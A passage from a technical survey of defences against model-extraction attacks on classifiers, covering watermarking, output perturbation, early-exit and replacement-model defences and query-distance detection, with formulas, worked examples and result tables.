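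The owner picks a target class and stores some watermark samples, which are composites of ordinary images from the model's domain. For each query $X$, the server takes the output of the model's last feature layer, $f(X)$, and compares it with the features of the $n$ stored samples $W_i$:

$$s = \text{clip}\left(d - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(X) - f(W_i)\big]^2\right)$$

The clip function keeps the similarity $s$ between 0 and 1, and $d$ sets how close a query has to be before the server alters the answer. If the model is at least 95% confident, the server replaces $s$ with $s^2$, which spares most clear-cut queries. It then mixes the model's raw scores, or logits, with reference scores from a real image of the target class:

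$$l_{mix} = (1 - s^{\alpha})\, l_{original} + s^{\alpha}\, l_{reference}$$

Finally, with probability $s^{\beta}$, the server returns the reference scores with a little noise, which makes the target the top class. Otherwise the customer presumably gets the mixed scores, although the printed formula returns the original scores.

For CIFAR10, Xu and colleagues set $d = 0.85$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 3$. If a query's average squared distance from the stored samples is 0.25, then $s = 0.60$, the mixing weight is $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and the probability of a flip is $0.6^3 = 0.216$. A simplified example has three classes, cat, dog and truck, with truck as the target. If the original scores are (3, 2, 0) and the reference scores are (0, 0, 5), mixing gives (1.92, 1.28, 1.80). The probability of "truck" rises from 4% to 37%, while "cat" falls from 71% to 41% but remains the most likely class. The server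 flips the answer to "truck" for about one such query in five. At an average squared distance of 0.65, $s$ is 0.2, the mixing weight is 0.04, and the server flips fewer than one answer in 100.

The owner doesn't have to train anything, but needs images for making the composites, a test set for choosing the three settings, and access to the model's feature layer. The comparison with the stored samples adds some computation to every query, though Xu and colleagues found that its share of the total computation shrinks as the data become more complex. The owner can change the samples at any time, for example after a leak.

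### Why hard labels leave little room for a mark

Xu and colleagues use information theory to explain why marks tend to fade when the thief sees only hard labels. They treat the answers as a communication channel that has to carry both the correct label and the mark. By Shannon's theorem, reliable transmission is possible only if the combined rate, $R_s = R_{label} + R_{mark}$, does not exceed the channel's capacity $C$. Soft labels leave room for a mark, because many different lists of probabilities have the same top class. A hard label from a ten-class model carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and Xu and colleagues argue that the correct label uses up all the capacity there is:

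$$R_{label} = H(X) = C \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_s = C + R_{mark} > C$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy, or average information, of a label. Adding a mark must therefore cause errors.

Their remedy is to spread the mark over many queries. The mark is a message of fixed size, while $N$ answers have a combined capacity of $N \cdot C$, which is far larger. A single flipped label reveals little, but a surrogate trained on thousands of answers can learn that "truck" becomes more common closer to the stored samples.

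The theory does not show that every earlier mark must fail. $N$ answers also have to carry $N$ labels, so extra queries alone create no spare capacity. That capacity comes from the flips, which sacrifice some correct answers. DAWN also sacrifices some correct answers, and in the CIFAR10 tests by Xu and colleagues its mark was as strong with hard labels as with soft ones. The theory does explain why DynaMarks, which never changes the top class, cannot work against a thief who uses only hard labels.

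### How many queries prove ownership

Xu and colleagues calculate the number of test queries an owner needs as

$$N = \frac{2\,(Z_{\alpha/2} + Z_{\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

The symbols have new meanings here: $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false accusations, $\beta$ is the accepted rate of missed thefts, each $Z$ is the matching point on the normal curve, and $d$ is the watermark success rate. With $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the two $Z$ values are 3.89 and 2.33, so the numerator is 77.3. A success rate of 0.1 therefore requires $77.3 / 0.01 = 7{,}730$ queries, and halving that rate quadruples the number of queries.

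The paper's opening comparison uses each method's worst result on CUB-200, the bird dataset. It lists 590 queries for Neural Honeytrace, at a success rate of 0.256, and 24,156 for MEA-Defender, at 0.040. The printed formula gives twice as many, about 1,180 and 48,300. The published figures fit a version without the leading 2, which is the usual formula for comparing one sample with a fixed value. The error affects every method equally, so Neural Honeytrace still needs about 2.4% as many queries as MEA-Defender. In the appendix, the figures for the worst case across all four datasets, 1,857 and 193,252, match the printed formula.

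The formula probably overstates how many queries an owner needs, because it ignores how rarely an unrelated model with 200 classes would give the planted answer. If that happens one time in 200, a binomial test like DAWN's needs about 40 queries for Neural Honeytrace and about 500 for MEA-Defender, at the same error rates. Neural Honeytrace still needs fewer queries, but the difference is 10- to 15-fold rather than 41-fold.

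### Results under attack

Xu and colleagues attacked each protected model with 50,000 queries. In the naive attack, the thief trains on the answers without changing them. In the smoothing attack, taken from *SoK*, the thief sends three distorted versions of each image and averages the answers. In the D-DAE and p-Bayes attacks, the thief tries to recover the original answers, using methods described in the next section. In the top-1 attack, the thief uses only hard labels. The table gives watermark success rates in surrogates built with KnockoffNets, and the last column gives the accuracy of surrogates copied from models protected by Neural Honeytrace.

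| Victim | Attack | DAWN | Entangled Watermarks | MEA-Defender | Neural Honeytrace | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Naive | 49.1% | 39.9% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR10 | Smoothing | 6.5% | 2.1% | 15.6% | 68.8% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR10 | D-DAE | 46.8% | 27.2% | 56.8% | 77.4% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR10 | p-Bayes | 49.8% | 39.6% | 59.8% | 53.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR10 | Top-1 | 49.4% | 8.9% | 40.8% | 47.8% | 81.6% |
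| CUB-200 | Naive | 45.5% | 50.4% | 69.4% | 52.8% | 42.6% |
| CUB-200 | Smoothing | 0.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 34.2% | 50.0% |
| CUB-200 | D-DAE | 42.7% | 16.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.7% |
| CUB-200 | p-Bayes | 43.7% | 26.6% | 65.2% | 25.6% | 54.5% |
| CUB-200 | Top-1 | 48.4% | 34.8% | 97.6% | 46.4% | 36.5% |

Neural Honeytrace's mark holds up best in the worst case, never falling below 25%, while smoothing nearly erases the other three marks on CUB-200. However, MEA-Defender has the stronger mark on CUB-200 under the naive, p-Bayes and top-1 attacks, and its 97.6% with hard labels is the highest rate in the table.

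The DAWN column is misleading. Xu and colleagues assumed that the thief sends only half of all queries, so about half of the recorded triggers never reached the surrogate, which is why so many of the rates sit just under 50%. DAWN as published keeps a separate list for each customer and would avoid this loss. Its collapse under smoothing may also be partly avoidable. Xu and colleagues describe their version only as flipping the labels of a random subset of queries, whereas Szyller and colleagues designed the coarse hash to treat similar images the same way.

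Honest users seem to lose some accuracy, but the size of the loss is unclear because Xu and colleagues give no figures for unprotected models. On CIFAR10, the model with Neural Honeytrace scored 91.4%, slightly better than the models with rival marks. On CUB-200 it scored 80.1%, compared with 82.4% to 82.7% for models with marks that require training. These figures measure only how often the top predicted class is correct on ordinary test images, not how far the method distorts the confidence scores. Users with unusual or ambiguous images probably fare worse, because the server leaves only confident predictions unchanged.

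The thief loses much more accuracy. Across all ten attacks on CUB-200, including four that use artificial queries, surrogates trained on the answers of models protected by Neural Honeytrace averaged 38.7% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% for the other methods. The gap was smaller on CIFAR10, at 76.7% compared with 82% to 86%. Neural Honeytrace therefore also works as an output perturbation, a defence that spoils the copy. The word "watermark" sometimes refers only to spoiling the copy. *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking* (Wang, Wu and Huang, 2024) uses it for learned noise that the server adds to queries for this purpose, and its method requires fine-tuning the victim.

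The main tests don't include a fully informed attacker. The D-DAE attacker had learned to undo other defences, not Neural Honeytrace, which may be why the CIFAR10 surrogate was so inaccurate. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues gave the attacker pairs of original and altered answers so that it could learn the alteration. The success rate on CIFAR10 fell from 65% to 12%, about the same as MEA-Defender's 11%. The owner would then need more than 5,500 queries, according to the printed formula. However, the surrogate reached only 64% accuracy, compared with 86% for the one taken from MEA-Defender.

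A thief also does better with good query data. When Xu and colleagues used the victim's own CIFAR10 training images as queries, KnockoffNets surrogates reached about 89% accuracy, and the watermark success rate fell to between 22% and 32%.

Because the flips are random, a thief can also undo many of them by sending the same image several times and taking a majority vote on the hard labels. In the worked example above, five repeats would cut the share of flipped labels from 22% to 7%. Xu and colleagues test averaged soft labels and single hard labels, but not a majority vote on hard labels. The owner could prevent this attack by basing each random choice on a keyed hash of the image's features, much as DAWN does.

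### Replacing the last layer

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains only the layer that turns the model's features into class scores. In a ten-class ResNet34, a common image network, this layer has about 5,000 of the 21 million weights. The owner needs 5,000 unrelated photographs and a small set of images from the model's domain, which can come from an online search, but does not need the original training data.

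Training repeats three steps. The owner first plays the thief and trains a small "shadow" model on the new layer's answers. Next, the owner searches for a trigger $\delta$, a small square pattern that makes the shadow model choose a target class whatever image it appears on. The owner then adjusts the new layer $H$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + \delta),\, y_{target})\,\big]$$

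where $F$ is the original model and $L$ is the cross-entropy. The first term keeps ordinary answers close to the original ones, and the second makes the layer respond to the trigger. After 30 rounds, the answers to ordinary images convey enough of this weakness for a real surrogate to inherit it. Mei and colleagues rehearse the theft in a similar way, but they train the whole model.

After a KnockoffNets attack with 30,000 queries, the trigger produced the target class 55% of the time on CIFAR10 and 78% to 86% of the time on three tasks with more classes. After an attack that uses only hard labels, it did so 76% to 93% of the time. Copies of undefended models gave the target class at most 2% of the time, below the 10% that Wang and colleagues suggest as the threshold for a claim. The mark also survived an attempt to prune the neurons behind it. With KnockoffNets on CIFAR10, the trigger worked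 less often than Neural Honeytrace's mark (55% against 65%), but it did better on the other three tasks and with hard labels. The comparison is rough because neither team tested the other's method, and Wang and colleagues did not try smoothing or D-DAE.

The surrogates were about as accurate as copies of an undefended model. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the new layer does not harm honest users, although it is only indirect evidence. They also present the trigger as a weapon the owner can use to make the copy fail on any image. Anyone else who discovers the trigger can do the same, and the copy's customers may not know they are using a stolen model.

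### Attaching a second network

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Free Fine-tuning*, leave the protected model alone and attach a separate small network. They train it on 5,000 ordinary and 5,000 marked images to recognise certain secret backgrounds and ignore everything else. For each class $l$ that the small network covers, the combined model adds the two outputs:

$$y_l = \alpha\, y_l^{\,small} + y_l^{\,original}$$

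In tests on six ImageNet models, the combined model gave the planted answer almost every time when the backgrounds were chosen from an image collection. Average accuracy fell from 64.3% to 64.2%. Backgrounds from a generative model are harder for an attacker to guess but worked less well, giving a 65% success rate and 58.1% accuracy.

The main robustness tests cover a thief who has the model file and fine-tunes the model, prunes it or distorts its inputs. With backgrounds from the collection, five of the six models still gave the planted answer more than 94% of the time after fine-tuning. Extraction would probably defeat the scheme, because the small network has little or no effect on the answers to ordinary images, so the answers a thief collects contain almost no trace of the mark. A thief who has the file and notices the small network could also detach it.

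## Altering predictions so that copies learn badly

Output perturbation alters a model's predictions solely to make copies learn badly. Neural Honeytrace also degrades copies, but as a by-product of watermarking them. Honest customers usually receive the same altered predictions as the thief, so the owner has to mislead the thief as much as possible while changing the predictions as little as possible.

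### A budget for alterations

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, write this as an optimisation problem. Let $y$ be the model's original list of probabilities and $\hat{y}$ the list that the server returns. The thief may process the answer before training on it, which the function $r$ represents. The owner then looks for

$$\max_{\hat{y}} \; L\big(r(\hat{y}),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k |\hat{y}_k - y_k| \le \varepsilon, \quad \arg\max_k \hat{y}_k = \arg\max_k y_k$$

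where $L$ measures how far the thief's version is from the original. The returned numbers must also be valid probabilities. The sum of absolute changes is the L1 distance, and it can never exceed 2. Moving 0.1 of probability from one class to another uses 0.2 of the budget $\varepsilon$, because both entries change. The other constraint keeps the top class the same. Some defences drop it and accept a small loss of accuracy instead.

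The owner cannot solve this directly, because nobody can know in advance which $r$ the thief will use. Most of the methods below assume the thief trains on the answers as they arrive.

### Prediction Poisoning

A thief trains a surrogate by adjusting its weights along a gradient, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, choose answers that turn this direction as far as possible from the right one. Let $G$ hold one gradient for each class, showing how each weight $w$ of the surrogate $f_s$ affects the log-probability of that class:

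$$G = \nabla_w \log f_s(x; w)$$

Training on the list $y$ moves the weights in the direction $G^T y$, a mixture of the class gradients. The server therefore searches for

$$\max_{\hat{y}} \left\| \frac{G^T \hat{y}}{\|G^T \hat{y}\|} - \frac{G^T y}{\|G^T y\|} \right\|^2$$

within its budget. Both fractions have length 1, so the expression equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction the thief follows and the correct one.

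The owner doesn't have the thief's network, so they use a stand-in with random weights. The method therefore plugs into a finished model and needs no training or data. But $G$ is different for every image, so the server has to compute the gradients and search for the best list before answering each query. When Tang and colleagues timed seven defences, only Prediction Poisoning and one of their own methods slowed the answers significantly.

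Orekondy and colleagues report that their defence raised the error rate of the thief's copy by a factor of up to 85. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this is possible only if the copy made without the defence was wrong less than 1.2% of the time. The 85-fold increase must therefore come from a very easy task.

The search is also only approximate. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaces it with an algorithm that provably finds the best answer to a slightly different problem, minimising the inner product of the two gradients. In later tests on CIFAR10, with customers losing one point of accuracy, this lowered the surrogate's accuracy to 78.9%, compared with 80.6% for Prediction Poisoning.

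### Treating unusual queries differently

A server that alters every answer has to keep the changes mild, and *D-ADD* (2025) argues that this limits the protection. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) alters only the answers to queries that look unlike the model's normal inputs. The server blends the model's prediction with that of a second network, $\hat{f}$:

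$$\hat{y} = (1 - \alpha)\, y + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\nu (y_{max} - \tau)}}$$

Here $y_{max}$ is the model's top probability, and $\tau$ is a threshold. With $\nu = 1000$, as in the published settings, $\alpha$ is almost always 0 or 1, so the defence returns confident predictions unchanged and replaces uncertain ones with the output of $\hat{f}$. The owner trains $\hat{f}$ to be wrong by minimising $-\log(1 - \hat{f}(x)_c)$, where $c$ is the correct class.

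This is not a plug-in defence, because the owner needs labelled data to train $\hat{f}$ and must also train the main model on unrelated images so that it learns to be unsure about them. Honest customers who submit ambiguous images also receive misinformation. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the served model lost 0.8 to 1.5 points of accuracy.

*Categorical Inference Poisoning* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) also evaluates each query separately. It assumes no limit on the thief's data or number of queries, and its poisoned answers are designed to let the owner verify a theft afterwards.

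### One matrix for every answer

Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, replace the search on every query with a single multiplication:

$$\hat{y} = yT$$

$T$ is a table with one row and one column per class. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the share of class $i$'s probability that the server moves to class $j$, so each row adds up to 1. Training a copy on the altered predictions resembles training it on a dataset with many wrong labels.

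To find a good matrix, the owner rehearses the theft, much as Mei and colleagues do for their watermark. A stand-in thief $g$ takes one training step on the altered answers, and the owner then adjusts $T$ to reduce

$$\lambda \big[-\log (yT)_k\big] + (1 - \lambda)\big[-\log(1 - g(x)_k)\big]$$

where $k$ is the model's original top class. The first part keeps that class prominent for customers, and the second pushes the stand-in away from it. The stand-in then trains on the new answers, and the cycle repeats. The owner needs images like those a thief would send, but no labels and no retraining of the model itself.

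| Victim and thief's images | No defence | Customers lose 1 point | Customers lose 2 points | Customers lose 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, unrelated images | 85.2% | 61.8% | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR10, related images | 91.8% | 84.1% | 80.6% | 77.5% |
| CUB200, unrelated images | 48.9% | 19.1% | 15.8% | 13.1% |
| CUB200, related images | 62.1% | 36.4% | 33.1% | 26.3% |

The table gives the surrogate's accuracy. The defence works much better when the thief has no images from the victim's domain. The owner had an advantage in these tests because the matrix was fitted to the same kind of images that the thief sent. A matrix fitted to related images still gave considerable protection against a thief with unrelated ones.

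Lost accuracy is a poor measure of what customers give up here. One optimised CIFAR10 matrix lowered accuracy by only 2.35 points but had a noise rate of 77%. If the model is certain that a picture shows a cat, a matrix like that gives "cat" a probability of only about 23%. The L1 distance between the original and altered predictions is then about 1.54, well above the limit of 1.0 that Tang and colleagues allow.

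The fixed matrix $T$ also looks easy to undo. When the model is nearly certain of class $i$, its altered answer is almost exactly row $i$ of $T$. A thief could send one unmistakable picture of each class, read off all the rows, and multiply later answers by the inverse of $T$, if it has one. On CIFAR10, recovering the rows would take about ten queries. Wu and colleagues assume that the thief uses the altered answers as they are.

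### ModelGuard's two methods

Tang and colleagues offer two ways around the unknown $r$. ModelGuard-W assumes a weak thief who does nothing to the answers. The owner would then like to maximise the cross-entropy between $\hat{y}$ and $y$, but the logarithm of $\hat{y}$ makes the problem hard to solve. Swapping the two lists gives a simpler one:

$$\min_{\hat{y}} \sum_k \hat{y}_k \log y_k$$

This objective is linear in $\hat{y}$, so standard linear programming solves it under the same constraints as before. The solution moves probability towards the classes that the model originally rated least likely.

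Suppose the model's answer for cat, dog and truck is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and the budget is 0.4, which lets the server move 0.2 of probability. The logarithms of the three entries are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, so the server moves probability to "truck", which has the lowest. Each unit moved there from "cat" lowers the sum by 1.79, compared with 1.10 from "dog". The server therefore takes the full 0.2 from "cat" and returns (0.40, 0.30, 0.30).

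With a budget of 1.0, the top-class constraint limits the change. "Truck" may tie with "cat" but not overtake it, so the best answer is (0.50, 0, 0.50), with the tie broken in favour of "cat". This uses only 0.8 of the budget. The customer still gets the right label, but the output now gives "truck" the same probability as "cat" and gives "dog" a probability of zero.

ModelGuard-S assumes the strongest possible thief. For $N$ queries and $C$ classes, Tang and colleagues prove that no recovery method can get its expected squared error below

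$$\frac{NC}{2\pi e} \exp\left(\frac{2}{NC}\, h(Y \mid \hat{Y})\right)$$

where $h(Y \mid \hat{Y})$ is the uncertainty about the original answers that remains after the thief has seen the altered ones. The owner should therefore make many different originals lead to the same answer.

The server keeps a list of stored predictions for each top class. When the model makes a new prediction, the server returns the first stored one whose distance from it is within the budget. If none is close enough, the server returns the new prediction and adds it to the end of the list. In the example above, if the first prediction in the "cat" list is (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), its distance from the real prediction is 0.30, so the customer receives the stored prediction instead. Every other customer whose real prediction has "cat" on top and lies within 0.4 of the stored one receives it too.

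If the server chose the nearest match instead of always choosing the first, its answer to a repeated query might change as the list grew. In a test on Caltech256, the everyday-objects dataset, 2,335 of 50,000 answers changed in this way. On those queries, averaging the old and new answers cut the thief's recovery error from 0.300 to 0.193.

ModelGuard-S needs no data or training and adds little time to a query. Tang and colleagues could therefore attach either method to any finished classifier, but they recommend ModelGuard-S.

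### The hard-label limit

In both versions of the worked example, "cat" remains the top label, so ModelGuard-W, like DynaMarks, does not hinder a thief who keeps only hard labels. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) raises this objection to an earlier defence that preserves the top label, and it applies to all such defences.

*Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on a bird classifier protected by Prediction Poisoning. The defence cut the surrogate's accuracy from 55.5% to 24.9% when the attacker trained it on soft labels (the predicted probabilities), but only from 31.3% to 30.7% with hard labels (the top class alone). Against the defended classifier, the attacker therefore got a more accurate copy by ignoring the probabilities.

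Changing the top class stops this but gives some customers wrong answers. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports an accuracy of 91.6% for an undefended model on CIFAR10. As the owner strengthened Adaptive Misinformation, accuracy dropped to 91.2%, 89.1% and then 85.1%. A stronger setting of Prediction Poisoning, without the top-class constraint, lowered accuracy to 89.5%.

An owner can reduce this trade-off by changing the top class mainly on inputs that customers rarely send, as Adaptive Misinformation does. In tests on bird images by Tang and colleagues, it cut the accuracy of a surrogate trained on hard labels from 49.1% to 27.3%, while accuracy for customers fell by one percentage point. The defence relies on the thief's images looking different from the customers'.

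### Recovering the original answers

An informed thief can also try to undo the alteration before training. The simplest way is the smoothing attack described earlier, which here uses random crops and flips and triples the number of queries.

D-DAE, an attack by Chen and colleagues, trains a small network to turn altered predictions back into the originals. To get training data, the thief trains small "shadow" models on public images and records their predictions. The thief knows how the defence works, so they can apply it to these predictions to get the altered versions. Tang and colleagues used 20 shadow models and a million pairs of original and altered predictions.

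Their own attack, p-Bayes, uses a lookup table. The thief applies the defence to many possible predictions and stores each one with its altered version. When an answer arrives, the thief finds every stored original that would have produced it and averages them, which gives the estimate with the lowest expected squared error.

In the worked example with a budget of 0.4, the thief receives (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). Only two original predictions produce that answer, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.10, 0.30). If they are equally likely, the thief's estimate is their average, (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), which recovers the probability of "cat" exactly. With ModelGuard-S, a whole region of original predictions produces the same answer, so the average is much less informative.

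Tang and colleagues compared the defences on four datasets, using the KnockoffNets attack with 50,000 queries. They let the defences alter predictions by an L1 distance of up to 1.0 without changing the top class, although Adaptive Misinformation and plain hard labels cannot meet the L1 limit. The table shows the surrogate's accuracy on CUB200, the bird dataset.

| Defence | Answers used as received | Hard labels | Smoothing | D-DAE | p-Bayes | Served model's accuracy |
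|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.1% | 66.1% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 82.2% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 49.9% | 49.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 71.2% | 82.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 52.1% | 27.3% | 49.1% | 39.1% | 71.6% | 81.2% |
| Server returns only the top class | 49.1% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 48.9% | 33.8% | 82.2% |
| Server rounds to one decimal | 63.3% | 49.1% | 59.3% | 46.1% | 66.3% | 82.2% |
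| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 49.1% | 29.8% | 23.1% | 67.7% | 82.2% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 49.1% | 52.4% | 45.5% | 55.6% | 82.2% |

ModelGuard-W does best against a thief who uses the answers as received, but the p-Bayes attack removes almost all of its protection. With ModelGuard-S, the surrogate's accuracy never exceeds 55.6%. Tang and colleagues conclude that ModelGuard-S is the strongest defence within the constraints.

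The p-Bayes column probably exaggerates what a real thief could do. To keep the lookup table manageable, Tang and colleagues filled it with lists close to the victim's true predictions for the thief's own queries, which a real thief wouldn't have. They added a lot of random variation and did not tell the attacker which prediction belonged to which image, but the result for Adaptive Misinformation is still suspicious. When that defence is active, the answer comes almost entirely from the misinformation network rather than the original prediction. The thief can hardly have reached 71.6% accuracy from such answers alone, so the information presumably came from the table. D-DAE, which needs no such table, did worse against this defence than using the answers as received, but it raised the surrogate's accuracy against Prediction Poisoning from 49.9% to 60.9%.

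In the row for a server that returns only the top class, smoothing raised the surrogate to 53.3%. A thief could do the same against any defence that preserves the top class by discarding the probabilities before averaging, so this figure is a floor for what a thief can achieve against those defences. Tang and colleagues didn't test this combination against ModelGuard, but the result would have to be the same. The following table compares the floor with the best attack on an undefended model.

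| Victim | Best attack, no defence | Hard labels with smoothing | Most that a defence can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 75.8% | 7.2 points |
| CUB200 | 71.3% | 53.3% | 18.0 points |
| CIFAR100 | 66.0% | 61.2% | 4.8 points |
| CIFAR10 | 87.9% | 86.2% | 1.7 points |

No defence that keeps the top class can do better than this floor against these attacks, however it alters the rest of the prediction. On three of the four tasks, the published worst case for ModelGuard-S is slightly below the floor, so its true worst case is higher than the paper reports.

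ModelGuard-S is therefore about as secure as returning hard labels, but it leaves customers some useful confidence scores. Tang and colleagues measured how well customers could use these scores to spot images from outside the model's domain, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hard labels gave a result of 0.5. ModelGuard-S gave at least 0.8 for budgets up to 0.75, and mostly at least 0.7 for budgets up to 1.5.

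### Restructuring or replacing the served model

Two defences from 2025 change what the server runs instead of adjusting its answers afterwards. Both make hard-label copies less accurate but barely affect the protected model's accuracy on ordinary test images, because they mostly change the top class on other inputs.

Luan and colleagues add extra classifiers, called exits, at several depths of a finished network. The server returns the answer of the first exit that is confident enough. Early layers detect only simple features, so the owner trains the exits to send unrelated images out early with poor answers and to keep ordinary images in the network for longer. For ordinary images, the loss is

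$$L = \sum_{i} \big[\, I(X; Z_i) - I(Z_i; Y) + \alpha_i s_i H_i \,\big]$$

$I$ measures how much information two quantities share. $X$ is the image, $Y$ is its label and $Z_i$ is the set of features at exit $i$, so the first two terms favour features that predict the label and contain little else. $H_i$ is the uncertainty at exit $i$. The sign $s_i$ is +1 at the last exit and −1 at earlier ones, which makes the last exit confident and the others uncertain. For unrelated images, the owner uses the same expression with every sign reversed.

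The original weights stay frozen, and the exits add only 0.47% more parameters. But the owner needs the labelled training data as well as unrelated images, which a generative network can supply. Training took 20 seconds for a small digit classifier and about seven hours for a large image model.

On the bird task, the defence cut the accuracy of soft-label surrogates from 55.5% to 15.3% and that of hard-label surrogates from 31.3% to 16.0%, while the served model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.1%. The server also answered about twice as fast, since many queries skip the later layers. Luan and colleagues report that the defence still worked against a thief who knew its design and copied its loss function and exits.

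The defence is also meant to hide the network's architecture. In a single test, a published attack that infers the width of a hidden layer from 300 answers was run against exits with widths of 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160, and it estimated 137. This matches none of the true widths, but it is close to 140, and one test is weak evidence. Early exits presumably also answer faster, so a thief might be able to tell the exits apart by timing the responses.

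Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, object that thieves increasingly have access to data much like the victim's own, so an owner should not count on their queries looking unusual. They replace the original model $f_t$ with a new one, $d$, trained to solve

$$\min_d \max_{f_s} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(f_t(x), d(x)\big) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\, L\big(f_s(\tilde{x}), d(\tilde{x})\big)$$

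The first term keeps $d$ close to the original on the training images $x$. In the second term, a simulated thief $f_s$ tries to copy $d$ on distorted versions $\tilde{x}$ of those images, and the owner trains $d$ to make this difficult. The owner repeats the process with three architectures and returns the average of their answers, because a thief copies a model less accurately when the surrogate's architecture doesn't match.

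Cheng and colleagues attacked a CIFAR10 model with artificial queries. The defence cut the surrogate's accuracy from 87.4% to 40.7% with soft labels and from 84.7% to 71.0% with hard labels. The early-exit defence left the soft-label surrogate at 53.9%. On CIFAR100 with hard labels, the defence cut accuracy from 72.6% to 55.8%, making it slightly less effective than early exits, which left the surrogate at 53.0%. The served model's own accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 94.9% to 95.5%, probably because averaging three models cancels some of their errors. Cheng and colleagues did not test a thief who adapts to the defence, leaving that to future work.

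The defences differ greatly in what the owner has to train and which data that takes:

| Defence | What the owner trains | Data needed | Work on each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction Poisoning | Nothing | None | Gradients for every class and a search |
| ModelGuard-W | Nothing | None | A linear programme |
| ModelGuard-S | Nothing | None | Comparison with stored predictions |
| Noise transition matrix | The matrix and a stand-in thief | Unlabelled images like the thief's | One matrix multiplication |
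| Early exits | Small classifiers on a frozen model | Labelled training set and unrelated images | About half the usual time |
| Adaptive Misinformation | The main model and a misinformation network | Labelled training set and unrelated images | A second network |
| MISLEADER | Three replacement models | Labelled training set | Three networks |

The first four plug into a finished model. Early exits leave its weights alone but still require the original data.

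### What altered answers can achieve in theory

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) analyses how much protection an owner can get for a given loss of quality, mainly for models that output a single number. The loss to customers, $U$, is the average squared change in the answers. The privacy level is the squared error that remains in the thief's copy after $n$ queries, assuming the thief uses the best available strategy and the model is the hardest one to copy.

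Take a thief who predicts each new value by averaging the answers to the nearest queries. For a smooth function of $d$ inputs, the thief's error depends on the defence as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Defence | Thief's error |
|---|---|
| None | At most $n^{-2/d}$ |
| Independent random noise | $(U/n)^{2/(d+2)}$ |
| The same shift added to every answer | $U$ |

Independent noise cancels out when the thief averages the answers. With two inputs, 100 times as many queries cut the error by a factor of ten. Averaging also removes noise that is correlated from one answer to the next, but more slowly. It can't remove a constant shift, however many queries the thief sends. Wang and colleagues prove that no defence can do better than order $U$ against this kind of thief.

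An owner who knows the thief's learning method can sometimes harm the thief's copy far more than the service to customers. For example, if the thief fits a polynomial and chooses its degree automatically, the owner can make the answers seem to come from a polynomial of higher degree. The thief then fits a needlessly complicated curve that predicts badly. As $n$ grows, the ratio of the thief's error to the customers' loss can increase without limit.

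For classifiers, Wang and colleagues turn the constant shift into a method called Misleading Shift:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(\log y + \delta c_k)$$

where $k$ is the class that the model predicts most often for the queries received, and $c_k$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. The larger $\delta$ is, the more every answer leans towards class $k$. The method needs no training and no data beyond the queries.

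They tested it on a language model that detects hate speech, trained on nearly 160,000 comments. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to train a copy with 85% accuracy. At an assumed one cent each, those queries would cost $10, while labelling the training data at the same price would cost over $1,000. Randomly shuffling some of the probabilities barely hindered the thief. Adaptive Misinformation helped only a little, and least when the thief's comments resembled the training data. Under Misleading Shift, the copy labelled almost everything as the majority class.

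However, a thief who understands the shift can probably undo it. With $\delta = 1$ and "normal" as the majority class, a comment that the model considers 60% likely to be toxic is reported as 36% likely. Customers who rely on the label will let it through. But the shift leaves the ranking of the comments unchanged, so a thief only has to lower the cut-off for "toxic" from 50% to 27%. A few labelled comments would be enough to find the new cut-off. The tests measured accuracy and a related score, which both depend on the cut-off, so they don't show whether the copy had learned the ranking.

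## Detecting suspicious accounts and making queries expensive

If a server can identify which accounts belong to thieves, it can ruin their answers or refuse to reply, instead of slightly altering everyone's answers. One odd image is weak evidence of theft because honest customers send odd images too. Most of these defences therefore examine a series of queries from the same account.

### PRADA's test on distances between queries

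*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures how far apart an account's queries are. Many early attacks start from a few real images and alter them in fixed steps, so each new query lies at a set distance from an earlier one. Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between honest queries to do the same.

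For each new image, the server finds the predicted class and measures the distance to the closest stored image of that class from the same account. To save memory, it stores only images that lie far enough from those it already has. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops the outliers and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic on the rest:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

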